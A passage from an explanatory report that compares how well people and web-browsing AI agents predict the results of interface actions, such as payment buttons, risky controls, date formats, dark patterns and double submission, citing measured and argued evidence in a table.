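The guidelines show that their writers expect people to make costly mistakes, but not how often people make them. The form experiments measure errors, but in laboratory or online tests where nobody could lose an airfare. People may well be more careful when spending their own money, but none of these studies tested that.

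### What people and agents predict well and badly

Only the next-page test by Chae and colleagues gave people and language models the same prediction question. The other measured entries below record what people or agents did, or how they labelled an action, so they are indirect evidence about prediction. Entries marked "argued" are based on reasoning or related evidence, not direct measurement.

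| What there is to predict | People | Agents or their language models |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two similar pages follows a click | Well: significantly better than the four models (measured) | Badly: barely better than guessing (measured, with models from 2024) |
| That "Pay now" charges a card | Well, from experience of paying (argued) | Probably well when asked, but an agent may not consider it before clicking (argued) |
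| Whether an unfamiliar button does something risky | Imperfectly: WebGuard's annotators had to carry out some actions to judge them (argued) | Badly: GPT-4o recognised fewer than half of the high-risk actions (measured) |
| Which date format a site will accept | Unevenly: format errors in 18.5% to 25.7% of typed entries, with the format displayed (measured) | Badly where the site doesn't reveal its format (argued) |
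| What a preselected option or trick wording leads to | Badly: avoided less than half the time in *SusBench* (measured) | Badly: also avoided less than half the time (measured) |
| That pressing a button twice may submit an order twice | Unreliably, since guidelines tell sites to prevent it (argued) | Unreliably, since agents often repeat clicks when a page doesn't change (argued) |
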